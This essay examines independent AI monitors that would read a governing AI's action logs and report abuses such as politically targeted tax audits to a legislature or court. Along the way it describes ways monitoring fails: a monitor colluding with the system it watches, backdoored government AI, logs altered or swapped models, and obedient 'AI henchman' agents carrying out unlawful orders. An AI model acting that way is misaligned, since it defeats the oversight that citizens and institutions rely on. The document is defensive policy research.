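# Independent AI Monitors for a Governing AI

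## The proposal and the case for it

An independent AI monitor is a proposed safeguard for governments that hand administrative work to AI. One AI system reads the records of another and reports signs of abuse to a body outside the executive branch. The monitored system is a governing AI, which makes or carries out government decisions and may be a single agent or many. It might rank benefit claims, choose which firms to inspect or, in more distant versions of the idea, command military drones. Its operator is the body that runs it, usually the executive branch, and its developer is the company or institution that trained the underlying model.

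A governing AI leaves an action log, which records its inputs, its outputs, the tools it used and, where the operator keeps it, the reasoning it wrote out while reaching a decision. The monitor is a second, separately trained AI system that reads this log. When an action or a series of actions looks suspect, the monitor issues a flag, which is only a report that someone should review the matter. The flag goes to the holder, the body that controls the monitor, such as a legislature, a court or an audit office. The monitor looks for authoritarian conduct, meaning the use of state power to weaken elections, courts, rights, opposition or oversight. This covers outright coups as well as democratic backsliding, which is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by people who already hold office.

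### From a logged action to a flag

Suppose a tax agency uses a governing AI to choose which charities to audit. Five weeks before an election, a deputy minister sends it a list of forty charities and tells it to treat them as high priority. Within eleven minutes, the system looks them up, notes in its written reasoning that most of them run voter registration drives or have sued the ministry, finds no rule that forbids the request, and sends forty audit notices. The action log records the deputy minister's account name, the list, the instruction, the database queries, the reasoning and copies of the notices.

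A monitor at the legislature's audit office reads the entries that afternoon. It compares the targets with the agency's published selection rules, which mention income and late filings but not lawsuits, and with the previous year's audits, which included two of the forty. Its flag lists the relevant entries and the rule they seem to depart from. It also gives an innocent explanation to check, which is that the forty might share an accountant under investigation for fraud. A human auditor rules out that explanation and sends the flag to the chair of the finance committee, who can call the deputy minister to testify or ask a court to freeze the audits. The monitor has not stopped the audits itself, and the notices went out hours before anyone outside the ministry knew of them.

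### What officials do now that an obedient machine would not

In a ministry staffed by people, the deputy minister's order would have passed through several of them. Someone might have refused it, delayed it until after the election, or called a journalist. In December 2024, after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, various military commanders refused orders. Those refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought.

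In *Liberty by Design*, a short book on democracy under automation, Fisher (2025) calls such habits implicit guardrails. No constitution lists them, but institutions rely on them because an illegal plan needs staff, and some of the staff will refuse or disclose it. In the starkest case, the military, most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under a direct order. This limits what a commander can attempt, and an automated force would remove that limit.

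O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, identify four losses from replacing officials with AI. The most obvious is resistance to bad orders. The law protects officials who refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute those who comply, and officials have moral and political commitments. A system optimised for obedience has none of these reasons to refuse. Another loss is the exposure of wrongdoing. The My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib became public because someone inside spoke up. Engineers will build executive AI to keep government secrets, and officials who notice this may give it their most controversial work.

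The other two losses are timely court intervention and attribution. Fast, coordinated agents may finish carrying out an unlawful programme before a court can halt it. The people harmed would then have to seek a remedy, and remedies against the federal government are hard to win. Software also need not identify itself, so if an AI agent hacks a rival politician, investigators may struggle to tie the act to a government office.

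Human refusal is an unreliable check, so its loss is easy to overstate. Officials carried out many bad orders long before anyone could automate their work. Refusal can also be undemocratic, since a civil servant can stall an elected president's lawful programme in the same way as a purge. O'Keefe and colleagues grant that reasonable people differ on how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check, and that a more effective executive would bring benefits. They expect AI systems to be obedient unless the law requires something else. Still, a check that often fails is better than none, partly because a ruler cannot know in advance which officials will refuse.

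Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, goes further and asks whether the friction was a strength of the system. Rozenshtein recalls Harry Truman's joke that Eisenhower, fresh from the army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. On this account, the practical impossibility of steering nearly three million employees has restrained presidents more than constitutional doctrine has. An AI trained on a president's preferences could apply them to every memo and permit in the government, including on matters the president has never thought about.

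A monitor would make up for some of these losses better than others. It is best suited to exposure, which leakers provide now. It would not restore resistance, though an official who expects an outside reader may decide not to give the order. It can read as fast as a governing AI acts, but the committee or court that receives its flag would still work at human speed. It would help with attribution only when the action passes through a system whose log it can read.

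### Where the idea comes from

Fisher proposes a remedy in *Rapid fire governance*, the sixth chapter of *Liberty by Design*. The chapter starts with the Inspector General Act of 1978, through which the US Congress placed inspectors inside federal agencies to report illegal activity back to it. Congress had no means of vetting, hiring and managing those inspectors, so it left that work to the executive, the branch they were to inspect. Fisher argues that AI removes this obstacle because automated inspectors need no management overhead, so Congress could run its own and increase their number with the size of whatever they inspect.

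Fisher asks for minute-by-minute access to every input, output and chain of thought of the executive's AI agents. Congress would also get computing power equal to the executive's, and the right to cut off funds for the executive's computing if it found unconstitutional behaviour. Both branches would vet the inspectors for impartiality. This vetting is in tension with the other provisions, because a president who can veto an inspector has some say over how well it can detect violations.

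Fisher also saw that the inspectors need inspecting. Fisher's answer is that people must vouch for the earliest trustworthy systems while people still build them, because a human workforce includes potential whistleblowers. Those systems can then audit their successors. Fisher also proposes that several independently built AIs audit one another, so that trust fails only if every chain of audits fails at once. How much this helps depends on whether the failures are unrelated, which Fisher assumes more than argues. The chapter is a survey of ideas, and Fisher admits at the outset that some of them are bad.

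Legal scholars approached the problem more cautiously. In an October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein proposed an independent inspector general for AI, an office staffed by people, including technical experts, with clearance to examine classified systems. Rozenshtein also warned that inspectors general risk capture by the agencies they oversee. By May 2026, O'Keefe and colleagues were posing research questions about a machine version. They asked whether designers could make executive AI report abuses to Congress automatically, send live updates to designated committees, or comply with subpoenas without further orders. They also asked, less ambitiously in their words, whether other AI systems could audit executive AI without revealing sensitive information. Such systems would be independent AI monitors, but the paper left open whether they could work.

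Forethought turned the idea into a list of demands. Governments should log their use of AI comprehensively and give the logs the legal status of federal records. Suspicious AI behaviour should trigger automatic flags to oversight bodies, ideally congressional committees or something like the FISA courts, which review American foreign-intelligence surveillance. Forethought is optimistic because, it argues, AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, since they reason in writing and create records as they go. The same article notes that government contracts with AI companies often require zero data retention, so the developer then keeps no copy and the only log is the one the operator chooses to make.

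According to Forethought, governments have yet to pilot and refine the auditing technology. The closest precedents it cites are attempts to audit companies that deploy large amounts of AI labour, and these would need adapting for classified settings.

### How a monitor differs from other safeguards

Testing before deployment shows how a model behaves only in situations that testers thought to stage. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how a government could be confident that a system it has bought contains no backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it act lawlessly under certain conditions, and whether Congress should approve systems one by one. Even a perfect test would certify only the system. The tax agency's system could have passed every test, because the abuse came later, in an instruction from a person. Forethought points out that, at the extreme, an AI that faithfully does what its principal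 wants is a catastrophe if the principal is staging a coup.

The operator's own monitoring comes much closer and may use identical technology. At a Washington event on October 21, 2026, covered in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommended a gateway that sits outside the AI agent, monitors its inputs and outputs, and can cut its access to resources. Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture described continuous monitoring of networks and tools. These measures protect the agency from its own software and from outsiders, such as an attacker who hides instructions in a web page that an agent will read. They offer little protection against the head of the agency, because an alarm set off by the deputy minister's order would go to the deputy minister's own department.

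A governing AI that itself reports abuse would need no second system. It receives each order directly, along with context that may be missing from a log, and nobody has to negotiate access. Of all the options, it is the closest replacement for the human leaker. But the operator buys this system, writes its standing instructions and can swap it for one less likely to report abuse. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that executive AI will not blow the whistle by default, because protecting secrets will be part of its specification. A statute could change the default, but someone would then have to check that the reporting function still worked after each update, which is much of a monitor's job.

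Self-reporting also requires one model to judge its own conduct. If it misread an unlawful order as lawful when carrying it out, it will probably misread it again when deciding whether to report. Mistakes in the other direction are harmful too, since a mistaken report discloses secrets, and an attacker who can plant text in the system's inputs might provoke one on purpose. A monitor has similar problems, but it adds a different model, under different control, to assess a suspicion before it is reported. The two arrangements are compatible, and a monitor could treat a self-report as one more entry to weigh. Law-following AI, which would refuse unlawful orders outright, is another related proposal.

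### How much governments delegate today

The best public count of government AI uses comes from the United States, where federal agencies must list theirs each year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory, 69% more than the year before and five times the 2023 figure. Some of that growth reflects changes in reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed to changed reporting requirements, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Among the uses whose stage is known, nearly 60% were pilots or had not reached deployment.

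The important entries for governing AI are the 445 "high-impact" uses, about 12% of the total, where AI is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. That test is narrow enough that it would arguably exclude an AI whose recommendations a clerk always accepts. Agencies used it to exclude 110 uses that the rules presumed to be high-impact. Brookings matched entries across years and found 32 that lost their higher-risk label between 2024 and 2025, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice.

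The inventory shows that the government relies on AI for a good deal of advice and sorting in sensitive areas. More than half of the Justice Department's entries support law enforcement, as do over a third of Homeland Security's. The inventory does not show AI agents running the government, and it leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, where abuse would be most dangerous and an outside count is hardest to get.

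Even among disclosed uses, more than 85% of the high-impact ones in operation lacked some of the information on risk controls that the rules require. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026 and that its chief AI officer later spoke of 139 approved ones. The bureau had not completed its risk-management requirements for any of the nine high-impact systems it had disclosed as in operation. Agencies struggle to supply an annual list, and a monitor would need a minute-by-minute record from them.

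Federal agencies already face pressure to take people out of the process. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) attributed that judgment to an Agriculture Department IT official in October 2026. The government has no settled policy on the matter, and Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, held that a human must always stay in the loop. The cost of AI also works against replacing people with it. According to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*, Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, expects federal AI use to slow for eight to ten months as introductory discounts end. Providers charge by the volume of data a model processes, so a monitor that read every log entry would incur the same kind of charge.

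Albania's Diella is the most famous governing AI and perhaps the one with the least real role. It began as a chatbot on the state's online services portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it the title of minister and the job of cleaning up public procurement. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that a year later its part in tenders was still unclear, and that the head of the procurement agency said officials had barely finished drafting the technical specifications. Meanwhile prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, on suspicion that its managers had rigged tenders for a criminal group, and its director was under house arrest. Nothing so far suggests that anyone misused Diella itself, but the case shows why an operator's assurances about its own system may be unreliable.

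Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported that on October 8, 2026, the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by 39 opposition lawmakers to the presidential decrees behind the appointment. The court's full reasoning followed on November 9. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court held that Diella is a platform without legal personality, not a minister, that a technological tool cannot create or transfer public power, and that the official who legally holds that power remains responsible for anything done through the tool. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wants human oversight and a way to suspend such a system if someone may have manipulated its data. By the same logic,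 a monitor could not acquire public power, and its flag would bind nobody until an official with legal authority acted on it.

Rama has since announced a second procurement system, Gjoni. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promises that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. This kind of outside scrutiny may work for a few hundred tenders, but it would not work for a tax agency that sends forty notices in eleven minutes.

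### The argument in seven premises

The case for a monitor depends on several premises all being true. If each of seven independent premises had a 90% chance of holding, all seven would hold about 48% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and a premise can hold in part. A monitor that caught one abuse in three might still make a deputy minister hesitate. But strong support for one premise does not make up for the complete failure of another. For example, an excellent detector is useless if its reports go to the person they implicate.

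1. Misconduct can be defined. People can describe authoritarian conduct well enough for a monitor to tell it from government that is harsh or unpopular but legitimate.
2. Misconduct is recorded. The conduct leaves a trace in the action log, and the log that reaches the monitor is complete and genuine.
3. Misconduct can be found at speed. The monitor can pick out rare abuses among a very large number of ordinary actions, soon enough to matter, without burying its readers in false alarms.
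4. The monitor errs independently. It does not tend to be wrong on the same cases as the governing AI.
5. The monitor reports without collusion. It does not withhold or soften a flag in favour of the system it watches.
6. The flag reaches a holder free of the operator. The executive cannot choose, starve, dismiss or intimidate the body that receives it.
7. Someone acts on the flag. A person or institution with legal power responds before the harm is beyond repair.

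## What would count as authoritarian conduct in a log

The abuse in the charity example was easy for the monitor to detect because the deputy minister's list broke the tax agency's own published rules. If the deputy minister had first rewritten those rules to make "public advocacy" a ground for audit, the same forty notices would have complied with them. To flag the notices anyway, the monitor would need a written standard that the operator cannot edit. That standard could be the law, a short list of forbidden acts, or the indicators political scientists use to track democratic backsliding.

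### Breach of law

The most developed legal standard comes from O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues. *Law-Following AI* (2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes government work should refuse illegal orders, and should also refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. It calls an agent without this constraint an AI henchman. Such an agent obeys the law only when getting caught would harm its principal, the person or body it serves, more than the offence would help. In one of the paper's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but if an AI did the same thing, there might be nobody to sue, because the law places duties on persons and an AI is not one. The paper therefore proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents directly, without giving them rights.

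They argue for law over morality as the benchmark, though they do not claim that law is a sufficient constraint by itself. Their first reason is legitimacy. Someone has to choose the moral values that an AI applies, and so far that has mostly been the staff of a few companies. When Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, many critics concluded that developers were building in their own politics. Laws come from elected legislatures, and courts can review them. People also broadly agree on where to find the law, its rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims, and a court can settle a dispute about what they mean.

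These reasons apply fairly well to a monitor. A flag that names a statute gives a court something to decide. The governing AI must either act or refuse, but the monitor has the easier task of reporting that an action is probably unlawful and leaving the verdict to people. Legal skill is not the main obstacle either. OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025 (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

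Deciding which laws should count is harder. Agencies often miss deadlines and skip signatures, and a monitor that flagged every breach would make the serious ones hard to find. *Law-Following AI* concentrates on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Participants at the workshop also worried about perfect enforcement, since automated checking can apply rules more strictly than legislators ever expected. They left open whether an AI should interpret a statute by its text or by its purpose.

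Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, sees problems with following either the letter of the law or its spirit. An AI that follows the letter can look for the nearest thing the wording permits. An AI that follows the spirit must work out what each rule is for, which, Hernandez Delgado argues, brings back the moral disagreement that law was meant to avoid. I would not go that far, because judges infer a statute's purpose from its text, legislative debates and earlier cases, and disputes about that purpose are narrower than disputes about justice in general.

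 That narrower dispute is still a dispute, though, and a monitor that reads for purpose will sometimes be wrong.

O'Keefe has since conceded, in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), that no set of rules covers every case, that clever AIs will find the gaps, and that an AI which exploits a loophole is still following the law. O'Keefe proposes that Congress approve the riskiest systems one by one and judge their "character", much as senators judge a nominee at a confirmation hearing. That might work for approving a system, but it is little help to a monitor that has to explain what is wrong with forty particular audit notices.

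### How backsliding stays legal

Loopholes matter here because elected leaders who dismantle a democracy often do it by legal means. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls this executive aggrandizement. The leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, through votes or the legal decrees of a freely elected official. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum approved about two dozen constitutional changes, including one that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the board that disciplines judges. Within six months, more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts.

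If a governing AI had processed those removals, each log entry could have cited a statute, named an authorised official and shown that the correct procedure was followed. A monitor that checked only legality would have found nothing to report. Meanwhile, plainly illegal methods had become rarer. Bermeo counts five executive coups in the 1990s, in which an elected leader suspended the constitution outright, and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013. South Korea's martial law in 2024 shows that abrupt attempts still happen, and a legal standard is well suited to detecting those.

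The gap is less serious than it might seem, because much lawful aggrandizement happens in public. People can learn without an AI that a parliament has passed a law or that thousands of judges have left office. A monitor is more useful for revealing what happens out of public view, such as how the ministry picked the judges.

### A list of forbidden acts

A list of authoritarian acts can include legal as well as illegal ones. It might include helping to cancel a scheduled election, detaining a sitting legislator, disobeying a final court order, choosing whom to investigate based on their politics, and deleting parts of the action log. AI companies already write bright-line rules like these for their models, though mostly about other dangers, such as weapons capable of mass casualties. Rival parties might also accept a short list.

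The closest existing template is the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook* (2025). The consortium's coders sort single events, rather than whole countries, into categories such as court packing and media repression, and record who did what to whom. The dataset holds 22,507 events from 152 countries between 2000 and 2023. One rule separates talk from institutional change, so coders record a president's speech attacking judges as a "precursor" of erosion and court packing as a "symptom". The codebook includes a warning that coders often confuse the two, and similar warnings for many other categories.

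Giving this codebook to a monitor unchanged would be a mistake. Its events come from student case studies and from reports by Freedom House, an organisation that rates countries' political freedom, so someone had already judged them worth writing about. The dataset mostly leaves out routine transfers of judges, so it cannot show how often a monitor using the same categories would flag innocent acts.

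Lists are also easy to work around. An official could ask a governing AI for fewer polling places in certain districts, a second check of some signatures and a delay to a printing contract, which may be enough to manipulate an election without cancelling it. Bermeo finds that election manipulation has moved from election day to the months before it.

### What democracy indicators measure

Indicators are better for detecting gradual change. The best-known come from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg. About half of its indicators are facts that researchers can look up, according to the description of V-Dem's *Varieties of Democracy Dataset*, and the rest are expert judgements. Researchers can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, for example, but they need experts to judge how far it does so in practice.

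Five experts typically answer each such question for each country and year by choosing a category on a scale. Experts differ in where they draw the line between categories, so V-Dem's statistical model treats their answers as imperfect measures of an underlying quantity. It estimates each expert's reliability and strictness, partly by comparing their ratings of the same hypothetical cases. The result is a score, usually between −5 and 5, with a range of uncertainty around it. If the ranges of two scores overlap, V-Dem is not confident that the scores differ.

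Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, explain how the project combines its measures into indices. Its electoral democracy index has five components, each running from 0 to 1: elected officials (E), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (X). Half of the index is their product and half is a weighted average:

Index = ½(E × C × A × S × X) + ½(E/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

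Because the product multiplies the components together, a low score on one reduces the effect of the others on the index. Suppose the score for clean elections falls by 0.1. If the other four components stand at 0.8, the index falls by about 0.033, but if they stand at 0.4, it falls by only 0.014. This is reasonable for describing a country but would be perverse as a test of conduct, because the same fraud would count for less than half as much where democracy was already weak.

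### From a country's score to one logged act

A log can also miss damage to judicial independence, even when every entry is accurate. *When Do Courts Resist?*, an essay on measuring judicial resilience, notes that V-Dem has separate indicators for the independence of the high court, purges of judges, court packing and government compliance with rulings. Poland's Law and Justice party lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges, which, according to the Democratic Erosion Consortium, ended the terms of 31 of the 83. If a governing AI had sent the letters notifying those judges, each letter would have given the correct date of birth and the correct statute.

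No single letter measurably reduces judicial independence. An expert who rates the whole year knows how many judges left, who replaced them and which cases they were hearing. A monitor that reads one letter has none of this information unless someone supplies it. It also lacks hindsight and the range of opinion among five raters. Similarly, DPLF's *Mass Removal of Justice Operators* observes that Inter-American standards treat security of tenure as a right of the individual judge, and so overlook what mass removals do to the justice system.

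Part of the indicator can be counted. A monitor could track the share of a court's judges whom the government removes in any twelve months, and compare it with the previous ten years. This measures much less than judicial independence, but it can be calculated from a log. V-Dem's hypothetical cases would also be useful. If the monitor and a panel of human reviewers rated the same cases, the holder could see where each sets the threshold for authoritarian conduct before any real flag depended on it.

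*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) treats authoritarianism as a set of practices instead of a type of regime, which is closer to what a monitor needs. The paper compares six AI systems, including American licence-plate readers and a Chinese policing platform. Features that enable such practices, such as weak oversight and largely ineffective safeguards, appeared in democracies as well as autocracies. However, the paper assesses whole systems, from procurement to oversight, and doesn't show how to judge a single act.

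### Selective investigation, worked through

Some abuse does not show up in any single file. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine AI agents at the US tax agency that pick political opponents for audit and leave no record of a deliberate choice that could support a court challenge. In a later article, O'Keefe describes a system that merges data from many agencies, finds thousands of unknown crimes, and pursues the government's opponents, who might all be guilty, while ignoring its allies. Neither article says how to detect the pattern, so the following method and figures are only illustrative.

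Suppose a tax agency's governing AI is allowed to audit anyone whose return contains a discrepancy. In one year it audits 300 of the 10,000 people who gave money to the main opposition party, and 88 of the 10,000 who gave to the governing party. All 388 files cite a real discrepancy. The gap between 3% and 0.88% strongly suggests political targeting, but opposition donors' returns might contain discrepancies more often.

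The right comparison is with people whom the system could have audited on the same grounds, including those it passed over. The monitor therefore sorts everyone with a discrepancy by its size:

| Discrepancy | Opposition donors audited | Governing-party donors audited | Opposition audits expected if party made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 64 of 400 (16%) | 217 |
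| Small | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 24 of 600 (4%) | 53 |
| Total | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 88 of 1,000 (8.8%) | 270 |

Opposition donors had twice as many discrepancies, which explains a good part of the original gap. Yet at each size they were still one and a half times as likely to face an audit. The monitor calculates the expected number of audits by dividing those in each row in proportion to the people eligible. There were 304 audits for large discrepancies, and 1,000 of the 1,400 eligible people were opposition donors, so the expected number for them was about 217. Across all sizes, they received 30 more audits than expected. The standard deviation of that total is about 8, so a gap this large would arise by chance roughly once in 4,000 tries. This method is called the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test.

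The calculation depends on records of people nobody investigated. If the log held only the 388 opened files, every decision in it would be defensible and there would be no sign of abuse. A defendant has the same problem, because they have only their own file and no list of the allies the system ignored.

The test also depends on which grounds for audit the monitor accepts as legitimate. If the ministry counts foreign grants as large discrepancies, and opposition donors receive most of those grants, then sorting by discrepancy hides the bias. The monitor should run the test with and without any ground that the operator has recently added. It can also compare how much unpaid tax the audits recover, since audits of opponents should tend to recover less if the system selects them on weaker evidence. This check is slow, and it can mislead when one group includes a few very large evaders.

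A more awkward problem is that the monitor needs data on who supports which party. Some countries publish political donations, but elsewhere the holder would have to compile a list of citizens by political allegiance, which a would-be autocrat would want. A separate body could match the names and give the monitor only the totals.

Statistical tests will not detect abuse aimed at only a few people. If a government audits three opposition leaders to ruin them, the extra audits will not show up in any distribution. The forbidden-acts list can cover these cases by requiring human review of every investigation into a candidate, judge or journalist. Even a strong statistical result would show only that the accepted grounds do not explain the gap, not that anyone intended it. A monitor that tests hundreds of agencies will also find some large gaps by chance.

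### Four hard cases

Emergency powers are hard to judge because they are often both lawful and necessary. In 2022, after a surge of gang violence, El Salvador's legislature approved a state of emergency that let President Nayib Bukele suspend freedom of assembly and due process. The Democratic Erosion Consortium codes this as democratic erosion, but accepts that suspending the law can be a proportionate response to a threat such as an epidemic. A legality test would pass any properly declared emergency, and a civil liberties indicator might fall in all of them. It is more useful to look at how officials use the powers. Ethiopia declared an emergency in 2021 in response to an advancing rebel force, and within weeks the authorities had arrested at least 14 journalists. A monitor could flag emergency powers when officials use them on people with no evident link to the emergency, or after the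 powers expire.

A lawful purge may be an improvement. Bermeo notes that some of Turkey's changes weakened military and civilian elites whose own democratic credentials were poor, and a new government that inherits corrupt judges has good reason to remove them. Counting removals would draw attention to a purge but wouldn't show whether it was an improvement. To judge that, a reviewer would need to know whether the ministry chose which judges to remove by their records or their loyalties, and who replaced them.

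A monitor should not flag an elected government's programme for being unpopular. If ministers close hospitals or cut benefits by lawful means, a monitor that relies on the law or on a sensible list of authoritarian conduct will find nothing to flag. Relying on democracy indicators is riskier. Coppedge and colleagues identify seven principles of democracy, including that a majority must be able to carry out its will. They report that they could not fully measure that principle, but they do measure limits on executive power. A monitor built on their indices would therefore register each check that a government removed, but would be much less sensitive to a civil service that blocked what voters had chosen.

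A legal standard works worst when the law itself requires repression. Bermeo describes Ecuadorian rules that made journalists legally liable for information that the authorities did not consider true, verified, timely and put in context. A law-following governing AI might enforce such a rule, and a monitor that checked legality might flag the AI if it didn't. Constitutional or international law may provide grounds for rejecting the rule, but only while some court is willing to apply it. *Law-Following AI* bases its argument on the legitimacy that law has in a republic, and that legitimacy shrinks as a government captures the legislature and the courts. The forbidden-acts list is more reliable in this case, provided it was written before the repressive law and the government cannot easily amend it.

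### Who writes the standard

Any definition of authoritarian conduct will take a political side, or at least seem to. According to idw, a German science news service, V-Dem's 2026 report counts the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy among ten newly autocratizing countries. A monitor based on that assessment would start with a finding against three sitting governments, whose supporters would have reason to call it partisan. Coppedge and colleagues themselves write that there is no consensus on what democracy means beyond a vague notion of rule by the people.

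Consulting a second index would not settle the matter. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook* (2026) credits its methodology partly to Svend-Erik Skaaning, who is also a V-Dem project manager, and several V-Dem scholars sat on its early advisory board. Agreement between the two indices is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected indices would be. The model that applies the standard may also have political leanings. *Law-Following AI* cites research finding that the political views AI systems express are closest to the centre left.

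One reply is to limit the list to acts that each party would want flagged if its rivals committed them. Such a list would include cancelling an election but not restructuring a ministry. It would also leave out much of executive aggrandizement.

Another option is to have the parties draft the standard together. O'Keefe proposes a congressional AI office with separate majority and minority staff, some shared nonpartisan staff, and protected funding for the minority. The office would review AI systems before deployment, but the same arrangement could produce a monitor's standard, preferably before an election whose winner nobody can predict. It would work less well where one party can outvote everyone else. The parties may also agree too easily, since rivals are unlikely to forbid an arrangement that suits them both. A volume from the American Academy of Political and Social Science (AAPSS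 2024) identifies collusion among elites as a way to erode democracy that need not concentrate power in the executive.

Publishing the rubric lets outsiders check the monitor's work and challenge a particular threshold instead of the whole enterprise. V-Dem's codebook, for example, lists the questions, the permitted answers and the method for combining them. It even specifies that an "extremely small" group of regime supporters means about 1% of the population or less. But operators can read the thresholds too. If the monitor flags a court after ten removals, a ministry may stop at nine. The holder could publish the categories and the reasoning but keep the exact numbers sealed for a year or two, though the public would have to trust those numbers in the meantime.

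## What a log can and cannot show an outside reader

Engineers design agent logs to record actions, so a typical log would leave out the people nobody audited, whose records the donor comparison needs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes one of the more detailed designs. For each action, the log stores what the model proposed, which automatic rules checked the proposal, who approved it, what command ran, what changed as a result, which sources the agent had consulted, which software versions were running, and which other agent had delegated the task.

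That design is meant for disputes such as who let a coding agent delete a company's database. It has no field for an instruction from a human superior, which is the entry a monitor of government needs most. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guides that do call for logs to include the name of the person who authorised an action. The guides also call for the software to write each entry when the event happens, which is sensible because someone who reconstructs an entry afterwards can leave out whatever looks bad.

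| Part of the log | Abuse that could go unseen without it |
|---|---|
| Instructions and who gave them | A minister orders the audits, and they look like the system's own choice |
| Data consulted | The system looks up lawsuits against the ministry before it picks targets |
| Tool calls, with their details | The system copies a citizen's file to a party official while its final answer looks routine |
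| Outputs | Two people in the same position get different decisions |
| Written reasoning | A choice that the rules allow has a political motive, which the system wrote down |
| Model version | The operator swaps in a more compliant system before an election and swaps it out afterwards |
| Human approvals | Nobody approved the notices, or one official approved all forty in a second |
| Cases passed over | Allies with the same discrepancies escape an audit |

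An entry that reads "email sent" is of little use without the recipient's address. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires at least seven fields in audit records, including the action requested but not details like the recipient. If an official approves an action by clicking "confirm" in the agent's own chat window, the agent wrote the only record of that approval. Zhao proposes that a separate server record each approval before the agent acts, along with the exact recipient and document it covers. Even this record would not show that the official had read the document.

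Reading logs this full is feasible, at least inside a company. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, OpenAI described in March 2026 how it monitors its internal coding agents. An AI model reads all their reasoning, messages, tool calls and outputs within 30 minutes of the end of a session. It misses less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from bespoke or local set-ups, but in a government the bespoke set-ups might be the ones that matter. OpenAI also develops and operates the agents and holds the logs itself, so nobody had to negotiate access.

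### Making a log hard to alter

The usual protection for a log is a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from data and that changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on its contents and on the previous entry's fingerprint. A checker can then recalculate the chain from the start and report the first fingerprint that doesn't match, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes.

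As a simplified example, suppose a log records how many audit notices the tax agency sends each day. The first day's fingerprint is that day's number. For each later day, the software multiplies the previous day's fingerprint by 7, adds the new day's number and keeps the last three digits.

| Log | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 12 notices, fingerprint 12 | 40 notices, fingerprint 124 | 9 notices, fingerprint 877 |
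| Altered later | 12 notices, fingerprint 12 | 4 notices, fingerprint 88 | 9 notices, fingerprint 625 |
| Tuesday never entered | 12 notices, fingerprint 12 | no entry | 9 notices, fingerprint 93 |

If an official changes Tuesday's 40 to 4 and leaves the rest alone, the later fingerprints no longer match. The official can recalculate them all, and the altered log will then look consistent. But if the audit office received 877 on Wednesday evening, it will notice that the log now ends in 625. Anyone could find a false entry that produces the same fingerprint as the true one under the toy rule. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

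The outside copy is therefore essential. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes, still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it. They publish fingerprints of batches of entries on a public blockchain, which reveals none of the contents. In their tests on synthetic data, the full system caught every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per entry, and publishing the fingerprints cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries. A legislature could skip the blockchain and have the operator send it the latest fingerprint every minute. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that simpler arrangements may be better when both sides have already agreed on an auditor.

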